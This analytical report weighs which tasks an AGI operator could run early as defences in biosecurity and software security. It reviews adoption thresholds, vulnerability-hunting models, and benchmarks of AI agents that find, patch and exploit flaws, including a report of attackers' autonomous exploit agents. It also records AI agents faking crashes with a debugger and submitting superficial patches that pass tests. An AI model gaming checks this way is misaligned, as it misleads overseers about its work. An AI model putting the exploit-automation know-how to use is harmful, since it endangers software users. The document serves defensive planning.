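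Adoption matters because some defences work only when many people or companies use them. A respirator protects its wearer even if nobody else has one, but DNA screening does little until most companies take part, since a customer who is turned down can try elsewhere. IFP's contributors worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker who keeps trying until a company ships the DNA, the police intervene or the attacker gives up. In their model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but protection improved rapidly above 50–60%. Their target is 80%, or about 160 of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. The exact figures depend on probabilities they chose. A defence that needs this many adopters will usually have a longer adoption lag, *L*.

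The breadth of a defence affects *e*, the share of the hazard it removes. Moulange points out that an attacker can pick any of more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them and for engineered ones. A vaccine against one virus leaves the attacker many alternatives.

The table applies the four questions to eleven tasks. The placements are judgements, and several depend on how the operator carries out the task.

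| Task | Would the output help an attacker? | Does it require working out the attack? | Who must adopt it before it protects anyone? | What does it stop? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | No | No | The owner of one building | Most airborne diseases | Defensive |
| Protective equipment | No | No | One wearer | Most diseases that enter by the routes it covers | Defensive |
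| Memory-safe rewriting of code | Little, unless it exposes flaws in the old version | No | One operator | A whole class of software flaws | Defensive |
| Formal verification | Only where a proof fails | No | One operator | Every flaw that the specification rules out | Defensive |
| Biosurveillance | A little, if it shows gaps in coverage | Partly, for engineered pathogens | Some sampling sites and a health service that can respond | Spread of many diseases, known and new | Defensive |
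| Synthesis screening | Yes, if it shows which orders get through | Partly | Most DNA companies | Many attacks that need made-to-order DNA | Defensive, with some results restricted |
| Patching known flaws | Yes, until users install the patch | Often in part | Each user | One flaw per patch | Defensive, with details restricted |
| Broad vaccines | Sometimes | Sometimes | One recipient | A family of related viruses | Disputed |
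| Vulnerability hunting | Yes | Yes | Nobody benefits until users install a fix | One flaw at a time | Disputed |
| Virus discovery | Yes, if it identifies likely pandemic viruses | Sometimes | Nobody benefits until a countermeasure exists | Usually one virus or family | Disputed, later by default |
| General biology | Impossible to say in advance | Impossible to say in advance | Varies | Varies | Offence-revealing by default |

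### Defences that work without knowing the attack

Clean air, protective equipment and memory-safe code do best on the tests because they are attack-agnostic, meaning they work without anyone knowing the particular attack. Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps reduce the amount of live virus in a room, whether the virus is influenza or one that nobody has named. Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop most programs from writing outside the memory set aside for them. A picture viewer written in such a language would normally reject the attacker's file even if its programmers had never thought of that trick. An AGI can therefore work on these defences without producing a recipe for the attacks they prevent.

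Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It can rule out many more kinds of flaw than switching programming languages can, but only those that the specification covers. A failed proof may point to a real flaw, which the operator should treat like any other vulnerability until someone fixes it.

Attack-agnostic defences still have limits. Clean air doesn't prevent a disease that spreads through drinking water, and memory-safe code doesn't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. People also use "agnostic" loosely, for systems that are agnostic about only some things. UKHSA, the British health security agency, calls its PRISM wastewater programme pathogen-agnostic because one sample could reveal known threats, new variants of them and previously undetected pathogens. PRISM can still miss a pathogen that doesn't reach the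 wastewater it samples. SecureBio plans to test whether its own system systematically misses any class of virus, and will hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker might exploit. The outsiders' list will be useful to an attacker until SecureBio closes the gaps.

An attacker with a copy of a detector could use it to check whether a design would escape notice. This complicates the case for the detection and tracing tools that Moulange prefers, which he says give attackers no advantage. The tools probably still favour defenders, because few attackers could redesign an organism each time it failed the check and still have it work. But an operator should be more careful about who can run the detector than about who receives its alerts.

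### The disputed rows

A broad vaccine targets features that many related viruses share, such as parts of the influenza virus that change little from year to year. An AGI could look for those features in existing genetic data without working out an attack. But researchers may also want to know whether a virus could evolve to escape the vaccine. The most direct way to find out is to predict or make the mutations that would allow escape, and the result would help anyone trying to defeat the vaccine. Franz warns more generally that countermeasure research can inadvertently reveal how to make a pathogen more lethal or transmissible. An operator can often do the vaccine design early and the escape studies later or under restricted access.

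The same approach works for synthesis screening. The AGI could check customers straight away, since this reveals almost nothing about weapons. Searching for sequences that get past the screening software is closer to planning an attack, and somebody has to be ready to fix the software as soon as the AGI finds one. IFP's contributors think customer checks and wider coverage are more urgent. As long as many companies don't screen, an attacker can order from one of them without disguising the sequence.

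Of the tasks in the table, vulnerability hunting produces the output an attacker could use most directly, and it protects nobody until someone fixes the flaws it finds. Whether it belongs early depends mainly on who can fix them. A company that searches its own online service can repair a flaw the same afternoon, so that search is a sensible early task. If an AGI runs the same search on the controllers of old industrial machines whose manufacturer has closed, it may produce a long list of flaws that nobody will ever fix, so that search should not come early. The manufacturer's former customers would gain more from help replacing the machines or disconnecting them from the internet.

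Virus discovery means collecting viruses, mostly from animals, and studying which of them could infect people. Its supporters hope to have vaccines and tests ready before a virus does. Cooke, in *Preparing for the unknown*, describes this kind of work at Imperial College London and elsewhere, but points out that scientists have not described most of the many millions of virus species. He argues that health systems also need detection that doesn't depend on guessing which virus will come next. An AGI could study far more viruses than people can, which weakens the objection that discovery covers too few. But it would also produce a better list of viruses that could cause a pandemic, and an attacker needs only one virus from that list. Detection that works for unknown viruses provides some of the same protection without creating the list, so it should come first.

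General biology is in the last row because it has no defined output, so nobody can answer the questions for it. The operator could divide it into narrower projects, such as improving wheat yields or explaining why some transplants fail, then move most of them earlier in the order and leave the rest for later.

### A label that anyone can claim

One objection is that "defensive" describes what people say about their work, and almost anyone can claim a protective intention. A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible can say that it is preparing for the same change to happen naturally, and a company that stockpiles exploits can say that it tests its clients' security. Moulange complains of papers that promise faster vaccine development when nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need the tool, and adds that a fair number of such tools would be useful for misuse.

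Official lists have a similar weakness. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures, tracing the source of an attack, safeguards for AI models and adaptive DNA screening. These are reasonable priorities, but "medical countermeasures" covers the escape studies as well as the vaccine design, so an operator who gave priority to everything on the list would run the escape studies too early.

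It is better to sort tasks by their output and who receives it than by their purpose. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) comes close to this approach. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent more harmful properties. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy moves away from lists of named pathogens. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it evade detection, if the consequences for society could be serious. A researcher who wants only to design a better vaccine can still fall under the prohibition. The policy also sorts by recipient, since it bars funding for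 research that involves designated countries, institutions or individuals.

Sorting by output is difficult too, because someone has to predict the output, and the policy needs a separate category for research that might produce one of the outcomes but may not carry a substantial risk of doing so. Sorting this way may also stop useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A task queue can be less restrictive than a funding ban, because the operator can postpone a study or restrict who sees the results without abandoning it.

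The policy would be a poor model for an AGI in one respect, because it generally excludes purely computational research until somebody proposes to make or modify a real organism. An AGI's work is mostly computational, and an attacker would want a digital design for a more transmissible virus. The operator would therefore have to apply the tests before the AGI starts on such a design.

Some risky tasks can be acceptable if only selected people receive the results. IFP's contributors helped with one study of whether DNA companies would ship dangerous orders, and reviewed two others. None of the three has been published, partly because they describe specific weaknesses. The contributors also oppose publishing a list of the companies that screen orders. The list would reward those companies, but an attacker could use it to work out which companies don't screen. They compare this with LoJack,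 a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. In the contributors' own model, however, coverage that low achieves almost nothing. A thief who steals a car with LoJack may be arrested, whereas an attacker whose order is refused can often try again.

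Defenders can misuse a defence too, and none of the four questions covers this. Forethought warns that some AI tools that help groups cooperate could also let a small clique gain and keep power. Biosurveillance raises a milder version of the problem, because samples from people contain human DNA. Grimm wants official guidance on removing it before anyone shares the data. So an operator should also consider what the intended recipient could do with the output.

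Who judges whether a task is defensive also matters, because a developer with a profitable biology programme has a reason to find its outputs harmless, just as a grant applicant has a reason to call a project defensive. Under the American policy, researchers first assess their own proposals, but an independent review body must approve potentially dangerous projects before they can receive federal money. An AGI developer could similarly require independent approval for disputed tasks, and show the reviewers the proposed output and the list of recipients before the work begins.

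## Have defences come before the attacks they answer?

Doing the defensive tasks first helps only if a defence can be ready before the attack it answers. People often conflate three claims about this: that somebody can invent a defence before anyone can carry out the attack, that people can have the defence in use before the attack comes, and that the defence can keep its advantage after attackers and defenders have both invested much more.

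City walls existed long before siege cannon but lost most of their advantage once cannon could break them. Similarly, an operator who has an AGI finish the defensive task first can be sure only that the defence will be invented early, not that it will withstand later attacks.

### Why attacks often come first

Defenders often learn what to build from an attack. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up the first computer emergency response team within weeks. Vaccine designers have a similar problem, because they usually learn about a new virus from the first patients. An AGI could work out some attacks in advance, but doing so would also produce offensive knowledge.

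People also tend to pay for protection after they have suffered harm. In 2020 the researcher Carl Shulman considered what it would take to house people in buildings as well protected as the highest-security biological laboratories. He guessed that with years of warning some rich countries could do this with existing technology, but only by mobilising their economies as they did in the Second World War. He did not expect any country to spend that much on a speculative danger. An AGI could make such buildings cheaper to design, but somebody would still have to pay to build them.

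Safety testing slows defenders much more than attackers. Regulators want evidence that a vaccine won't hurt the healthy people who take it, and a hospital can't install a software patch that might stop its equipment from working. Attackers have no such duty to their victims. Turner (2025) adds in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* that attackers can keep trying after repeated failures. An AGI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but trial volunteers' immune systems would take as long to respond as they do now.

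### Cases where defence led

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling messages that the American government adopted in 1977, resisted an attack that nobody had yet published. By 1974 its designers at IBM knew that an attacker could learn about the secret key by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of slightly different messages. They built the cipher to resist this attack and, at the request of the National Security Agency, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. The defence was in use more than a decade before the attack became public because the defenders had found the attack themselves and kept it secret.

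But DES later lost its advantage. Its key was short enough that a purpose-built machine could try every possibility, as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government had begun looking for a replacement only in 1997, and adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

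Defenders started earlier against quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first three standards designed to resist such a machine in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result but before anyone had publicly shown a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack. The slow public review also gave researchers time to find weaknesses. In 2022 two of them broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before it could become a standard. However, an attacker who recorded messages sent under the old encryption can still decrypt them once a suitable machine exists.

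Memory safety was invented long before it was widely used. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare's team in Britain built a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that made programs check every access to a list against the list's length. Such checks stop overflows like the one in the earlier picture viewer example. The team wanted to catch ordinary mistakes, and when it offered to let customers turn the checks off for speed, they refused. A study for the US Air Force described the overflow attack in 1972, and the Morris worm used it in 1988. By then programmers were writing most operating systems and network software in C, a fast language without these checks. Rust, which offers memory safety and much of C's speed, had its first stable release only in 2015.

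Vaccine platforms are methods that developers can adapt to a new pathogen by changing one component. In 2017, researchers working on vaccines for MERS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system should learn to recognise. After Chinese scientists released the COVID-19 virus's genome on 11 January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The platform existed before the outbreak, but more than a million people had died by the time anyone outside a trial could receive the vaccine.

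aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, gives 326 days as the time to the first COVID vaccines, which the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut to 100 for future outbreaks. aghuff thinks 100 days would be decisive against a pathogen that changes slowly, but much less so against one like influenza that keeps escaping immunity. Early invention would then give no lasting advantage.

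A defence can also arrive just in time. According to IBM, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were already tracking. The developers fixed it before the attackers had developed a way to exploit it.

In most of these cases, either defenders could foresee the attack or the defence was worth having for another reason. IBM's designers and NIST knew what they were defending against. Hoare's customers wanted programs that didn't give wrong answers, and would have paid for the checks even if computer crime had never existed. DNA companies began screening orders before any known attack with made-to-order DNA. People may adopt defences with everyday benefits, such as clean indoor air, without waiting for a disaster, so an operator has reason to favour them.

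### What happens when both sides search harder

DES lost its advantage as computing became cheaper for everyone. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the general effect of such growth by comparing an attacker's prospects as attacker and defender both invest more. It concludes that more investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their main example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them, and defenders enough to find *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. The defenders fix whatever they find. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one the defenders missed. The expected number of flaws the attackers can use is therefore

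*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side finds only ten of the 100 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. More searching gives attackers more to use until each side finds half the flaws. After that, they have less to use because most of the flaws they find have already been fixed. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and the expected number of usable flaws in this example does not fall below one until defenders find 99 of the 100. Defenders can therefore be well past the peak and still be at risk.

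The early rise happens because attackers are searching harder too. If attackers always find 20 flaws, and defenders go from finding 20 to finding 90, the number of usable flaws falls from 16 to 2. A developer with the only AGI is in this position, provided that the list of flaws doesn't leak. Suppose attackers later get a comparable system and find 90 flaws. They can use 9 of them if defenders have already found and fixed 90, but 72 if defenders have found and fixed only 20. Searching early is therefore valuable even if it doesn't keep attackers out altogether.

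The value of searching for flaws first depends heavily on whether attackers would find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender discovers, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this can hold when both sides search little, but not when defenders find most of the flaws. They also suggest that highly optimised automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people do. If both sides use similar AI systems, a defender who searches first may fix the flaws that attackers would have found.

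The basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, or they never reach the favourable end of the table. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it, which assumes an adoption lag of zero. If half of all users haven't installed the fixes, attackers can still use those flaws against that half.

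Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole border. The pattern holds only if defenders can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this with missiles, because some interceptors always miss and interceptors packed closely enough to leave no gaps would interfere with each other. Adding missiles on both sides would then lead to more hits on the ship.

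### How well AI systems attack and repair

On Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, it matters whether AI systems repair flaws as well as they find them. The largest public test is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse its design and results in *SoK*. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs written in C and Java. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working, with more points for faster answers. The organisers also tested each patch against the triggering inputs that other teams had found, so a patch that blocked only one version of the attack could fail.

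According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA (2024) counted 22 planted flaws found (37%) and 15 patched (25%). The systems had become much better at finding flaws and somewhat better at fixing the ones they found, patching 68% of those in the semifinal and 80% in the final.

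Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula applies to these figures if attackers have tools as good as the defenders' and search independently. In the semifinal, attackers would have found 37% of the flaws and defenders would have left 75% unpatched, so attackers could have used about 28% of the total. In the final, attackers would have found 86%, with 32% unpatched, which also gives about 28%, so a year of rapid progress would have left them no worse off. If attackers found 95% of the flaws and defenders patched 95%, the share would drop to about 5%. This is a rough illustration, since the two rounds used different flaws and the percentages combine the work of many teams, while a real defender might run only one system.

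The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted, but they couldn't fix all of them. DARPA reports 18 flaws, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12.

Some patches that pass automatic tests are wrong. The same analysis tested two simpler repair agents on the planted flaws, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and people checked every patch that passed. They rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped a program from running forever by limiting the number of steps, without correcting the error that caused the loop. Others fixed one path to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did in ways that the tests didn't cover. Among the finalists, the winner, Team Atlanta, had 84% of its patches accepted, but two other teams had fewer than a third accepted. An operator who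 relied on automatic tests might therefore count many flaws as fixed when they weren't.

The AI Cyber Challenge provides little evidence about attack skills, because an input that crashes a program is usually far from a working break-in. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare attack and defence more directly in *BountyBench*. They chose 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and made three tasks for AI agents from each: finding the flaw without being told where it was, exploiting it when given a description, and patching it when given a description.

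One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another user's project. To exploit it, an agent had to log in as one user and delete a particular project belonging to another. To patch it, the agent had to write a few words of code to check that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
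| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents built by the researchers | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

The first three agents are commercial coding tools and were much better at repair than exploitation, while the researchers' own agents were about equally good at both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both groups. It was better at repair inside Claude Code and better at exploitation inside the researchers' agent, where it had the highest exploitation score of any agent. The difference between repair and exploitation in this test therefore came partly from the tools around the model. This is encouraging for an operator who wants an AGI to be better at defence than attack, but anyone with access to the model could build different tools.

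The patching scores are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues told the agents what the flaw was, and counted a patch as successful if the program still passed its checks and one known exploit no longer worked. If human reviewers rejected these patches at the same rate as patches from the simpler agents in the AI Cyber Challenge, a score of 90% would fall to roughly 50–55%, close to the exploitation scores. Finding flaws was much harder than patching or exploiting them, with a best score of 12.5%. Today's models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date, but the difference between patching a described flaw and finding an unknown one still matters to anyone planning a defensive task.

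More recent work has not made such comparisons easy. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found that researchers often test their agents in ways that can't be compared, with some using real systems and others using artificial tasks. A success rate also doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within its permitted scope, which matters if an operator plans to let it change working software.

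None of these tests shows whether a deployed system would be safer. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers supplied programs that were ready to test and gave each team $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, which few volunteer maintainers could afford. A patch scored points as soon as it worked, but in practice a maintainer has to accept it and users have to install it. Efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model, face the same delay. Real attackers can also combine several flaws, steal a password or wait for a mistake, and they adapt when a defence works. IBM says most defenders aren't yet using the tools they already have.

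### Does biology favour the attacker?

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and many specialists think the balance there is less favourable to defenders than in software. Turner summarises a 2025 report for RAND by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which describes five differences between biological attack and defence. Four favour the attacker, and two of these match Moulange's points that pathogens spread by themselves and that defenders have to prepare for all of them. The report adds that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with billions for vaccine doses and stockpiles, and that attackers can fail many times while defenders have to succeed every time. The fifth difference favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but Turner expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

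The number of possible attackers makes this worse. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, imagines 3,000 biologists who know how to make civilisation collapse, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, the figure falls to 23 years. Sotos chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody knows whether even one person has this ability. But the calculation shows why spreading the knowledge could matter more than any one person's intentions.

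Shulman gives the best reply to the pessimists, arguing that people can build defences in advance without knowing which attack will come. They can use genetic sequencing to detect pathogens, he argues, and block them with physical barriers and sterilisation. If sequencing keeps getting cheaper, Shulman expects many countries to be able to test continuously for new pathogens by 2050, perhaps even in the air-conditioning systems of individual buildings. Early detection would let them isolate infected people quickly. In the Italian town of Vò, testing everyone for COVID-19 and isolating those infected cut the share of people with the virus from 3% to 0.3% in ten days, and then to zero.

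Shulman's proposal answers some of the RAND report's points better than others. A filter that is already running doesn't have to catch up with a spreading virus. Barriers can also be imperfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, preventing a little more than two-thirds of infections is enough to make an outbreak shrink. For a more contagious pathogen, the share would have to be higher, such as more than nine-tenths if each person would infect ten. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders could cover every route into the body because there are few of them, though they could never cover every possible pathogen.

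Shulman also gives a calculation for research that can help either side. If a technology has a 60% chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only a fifth of the good it might do. By this reasoning, an operator should prefer a modest improvement in air filters to a more impressive biological discovery that might help attackers almost as much as it helps defenders.

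The proposal is weakest on cost. Shulman estimates that a highest-security laboratory costs $700 to $1,200 per square foot, about the same as a home in San Francisco, though mass production should make such buildings much cheaper. He thinks societies might build them widely if AI and robotics made everyone far richer, or if the danger became obvious. Much of the technology already exists, and his argument gives good reason to think that a biological defence can keep its advantage once it is in place, but less reason to expect it to be in use before a serious attack.

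Better protection could also encourage some attackers. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that has never used its contagious weapons because the disease would spread back to its own people. A neighbour then seals its borders against a different enemy, which makes it much safer for the first country to attack that neighbour with a biological weapon. Shulman concedes that better protective equipment might make people in weapons programmes less afraid of accidents. Neither problem applies much to attackers who don't care about surviving, so whether a defence helps depends partly on whom it is meant to stop.

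## What happens when finding and fixing a flaw also shows attackers how to use it?

Repairing a software flaw gives attackers two chances to learn about it. Before the maintainers release a fix, a thief could steal the finder's description of the flaw and use it immediately. Once the fix is out, anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. In the small model, both leaks add to *q*, the share of the full hazard that a defensive task releases.

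### The list of unfixed flaws

In September 2015 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had been reading the private part of its bug tracker. The intruder had the password of a privileged user, who had reused it on another website. The intruder could read about 185 restricted entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these flaws. The other ten remained unfixed for between a few days and eleven months, and Mozilla believed somebody had used one of them to attack Firefox users.

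An AI can produce a far longer list of flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 629. The remaining reports, more than 4,000, would be useful to an attacker who stole them, although some were probably false alarms.

The list of unfixed flaws grows whenever the AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose an AGI finds 1,000 flaws in a day and the maintainers can fix ten a week. The average flaw stays on the list for about fifty weeks, and the last one for nearly two years. If the AGI instead finds ten a week, the maintainers fix just as many by any given date, but a thief who steals the list gets about ten flaws instead of several hundred.

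If the search is slow, maintainers have to start fixing flaws before they have the complete list, so they can't be sure of fixing the most dangerous ones first. A reasonable compromise would be to search the most exposed programs first and pause when the backlog of unfixed flaws gets too long. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches.

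### What a patch gives away

An attacker who sees the one-line fix for the picture viewer described earlier learns that older versions don't check the size of the data and that every computer without the update is still vulnerable.

Security researchers call a flaw an n-day when the software's maker has released a fix but some users haven't installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives Google's explanation of why attackers find AI more useful for n-days: the AI has to search a whole program to find a zero-day, but for an n-day it mainly has to read the old code, the new code and the maintainers' notes on the change.

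In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents can turn a patch for the Linux kernel into a proof of concept, a program that triggers the flaw the patch fixes. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most cloud servers and on Android phones. The researchers took 100 flaws from a Google reward programme in which people demonstrate working attacks. For each flaw, they gave an agent the patch and a virtual machine running the last kernel version before it. The agent could read the code, write and run test programs, and inspect the results with a debugger, but had no internet access.

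A kernel crash counted as a success. The researchers checked by hand that the stronger model's crashes came from the right flaw. In four cases an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, and they counted these as failures.

| Model | Flaws triggered in one attempt | Average time per flaw | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high reasoning | 56% | 19 minutes | $4.02 |
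| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning | 47% | 34 minutes | $4.66 |

The averages include failed attempts, so the stronger model cost about $7 for each flaw it triggered. Repeated runs raised its total to 64%. Both models did nearly as well on flaws whose patches came out after their training data ended, which suggests they weren't simply reproducing published attacks.

Triggering a flaw is only an early step in an attack. An attacker who wants to control the computer still has to turn the crash into a working exploit, and modern kernels have protections that make this difficult. The agents also struggled with flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost the same moment. The stronger model triggered 29% of these, compared with 64% of the rest. But both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

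In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems made of several AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the report's main finding is that Google had, for the first time, seen attackers automate both the search for flaws and the attacks that use them, with nobody directing the process. Google's analysts learned this from a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The server held software, which Google calls exploit_agent, that used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after security fixes, work out what flaw had been fixed, write an exploit and launch it.

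The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in a configuration file described the tool as a pilot. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker automated every step through to unauthorised access. The case is strong evidence that the process can run unattended, but we can't tell much from a single pilot about how often it succeeds.

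Other evidence suggests that discovery and exploitation are both generally getting faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both. New disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. That August, researchers used AI to produce working attacks in a day after two flaws in office printing software were disclosed. Hindustan Times reports that by the fourth day, an attacker who was probably also using AI was attacking hundreds of organisations.

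AI also produces many exploits that don't work. Official fixes for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, came out on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits for these flaws then appeared online, but they didn't work, according to Help Net Security. Defenders had to test them anyway. Failed exploits may slow careless attackers, but an attacker with a test machine can discard them automatically, as Pu and colleagues' agents did.

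### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI could search for flaws. In 2005, Rescorla doubted that attackers find the same flaws as defenders, and also pointed out that publishing a patch can do harm. Any attacker can learn from the patch about a flaw they might never have discovered, and some will use the flaw against people who are slow to update.

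A simple calculation, which is not Rescorla's own, shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would eventually find the flaw by themselves. If they do, they use it secretly and cause harm *S* until somebody notices. The maintainers then release a patch, and attackers cause further harm *P* to people who haven't installed it. If the defender publishes first, only *P* occurs. Publishing is better when

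*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*, or *p* > *P*/(*S* + *P*).

*p* has to be above 50% if secret use would do as much harm as the attacks that follow a patch, and above 20% if secret use would do four times as much. If users update so quickly that *P* is only a twentieth of *S*, *p* only has to be above about 5%. AI tools that turn patches into exploits increase *P* and so strengthen Rescorla's case.

Two studies in 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected. Outsiders had found and published 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile after a year, and about 40% over the fourteen years the data covered. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15–20% had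 at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The studies counted different things. RAND's figure leaves out flaws that a second group found and kept secret, so it probably underestimates total rediscovery. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching for flaws, often for rewards, and the rate is probably lower for obscure software. Neither study measured the chance that an attacker would find a flaw that a defender had already found, which is what *p* requires. Both figures also cover one year, but many flaws stay in software for much longer. For a flaw that would otherwise remain for a decade, even RAND's data suggest a fairly high *p*.

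The number of remaining flaws matters too. If all flaws are equally easy to find and attackers find 20, the chance that they find a particular one is 20% when there are 100 flaws but 0.2% when there are 10,000. With 10,000 flaws, an attacker who loses one to a patch can also easily find another. Rescorla studied several operating systems and found no clear evidence that discoveries were using up the supply of flaws.

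In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence that the supply of flaws was running down in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in the original code less and less often. The improvement was slow, since the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years. The supply may never run down in a program whose developers add a lot of new code.

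AI search could find most of the flaws in a program, which would use up the supply much faster. It could also increase the overlap between the flaws that different searchers find, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest, because copies of a model have the same training and may notice the same things. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public code.

Pu and colleagues' repeated runs give a rough idea of how similar the results might be. Their stronger model triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in its first run and 52 in its second, with 45 in common. If every flaw had been equally hard to trigger, about 29 would have been in common by chance. The second run triggered 80% of the flaws that the first had triggered, and 16% of the others. These figures probably overstate the overlap in a real search, because the same model did both runs and had the patch to guide it.

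Attackers also appear to be using AI to search for flaws. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI's help. Google found the flaw before the attacker could carry out a planned large-scale attack, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. However, a defender who learns of a flaw by watching an attacker hasn't found it independently, so such cases don't measure how often attackers and defenders independently find the same flaws.

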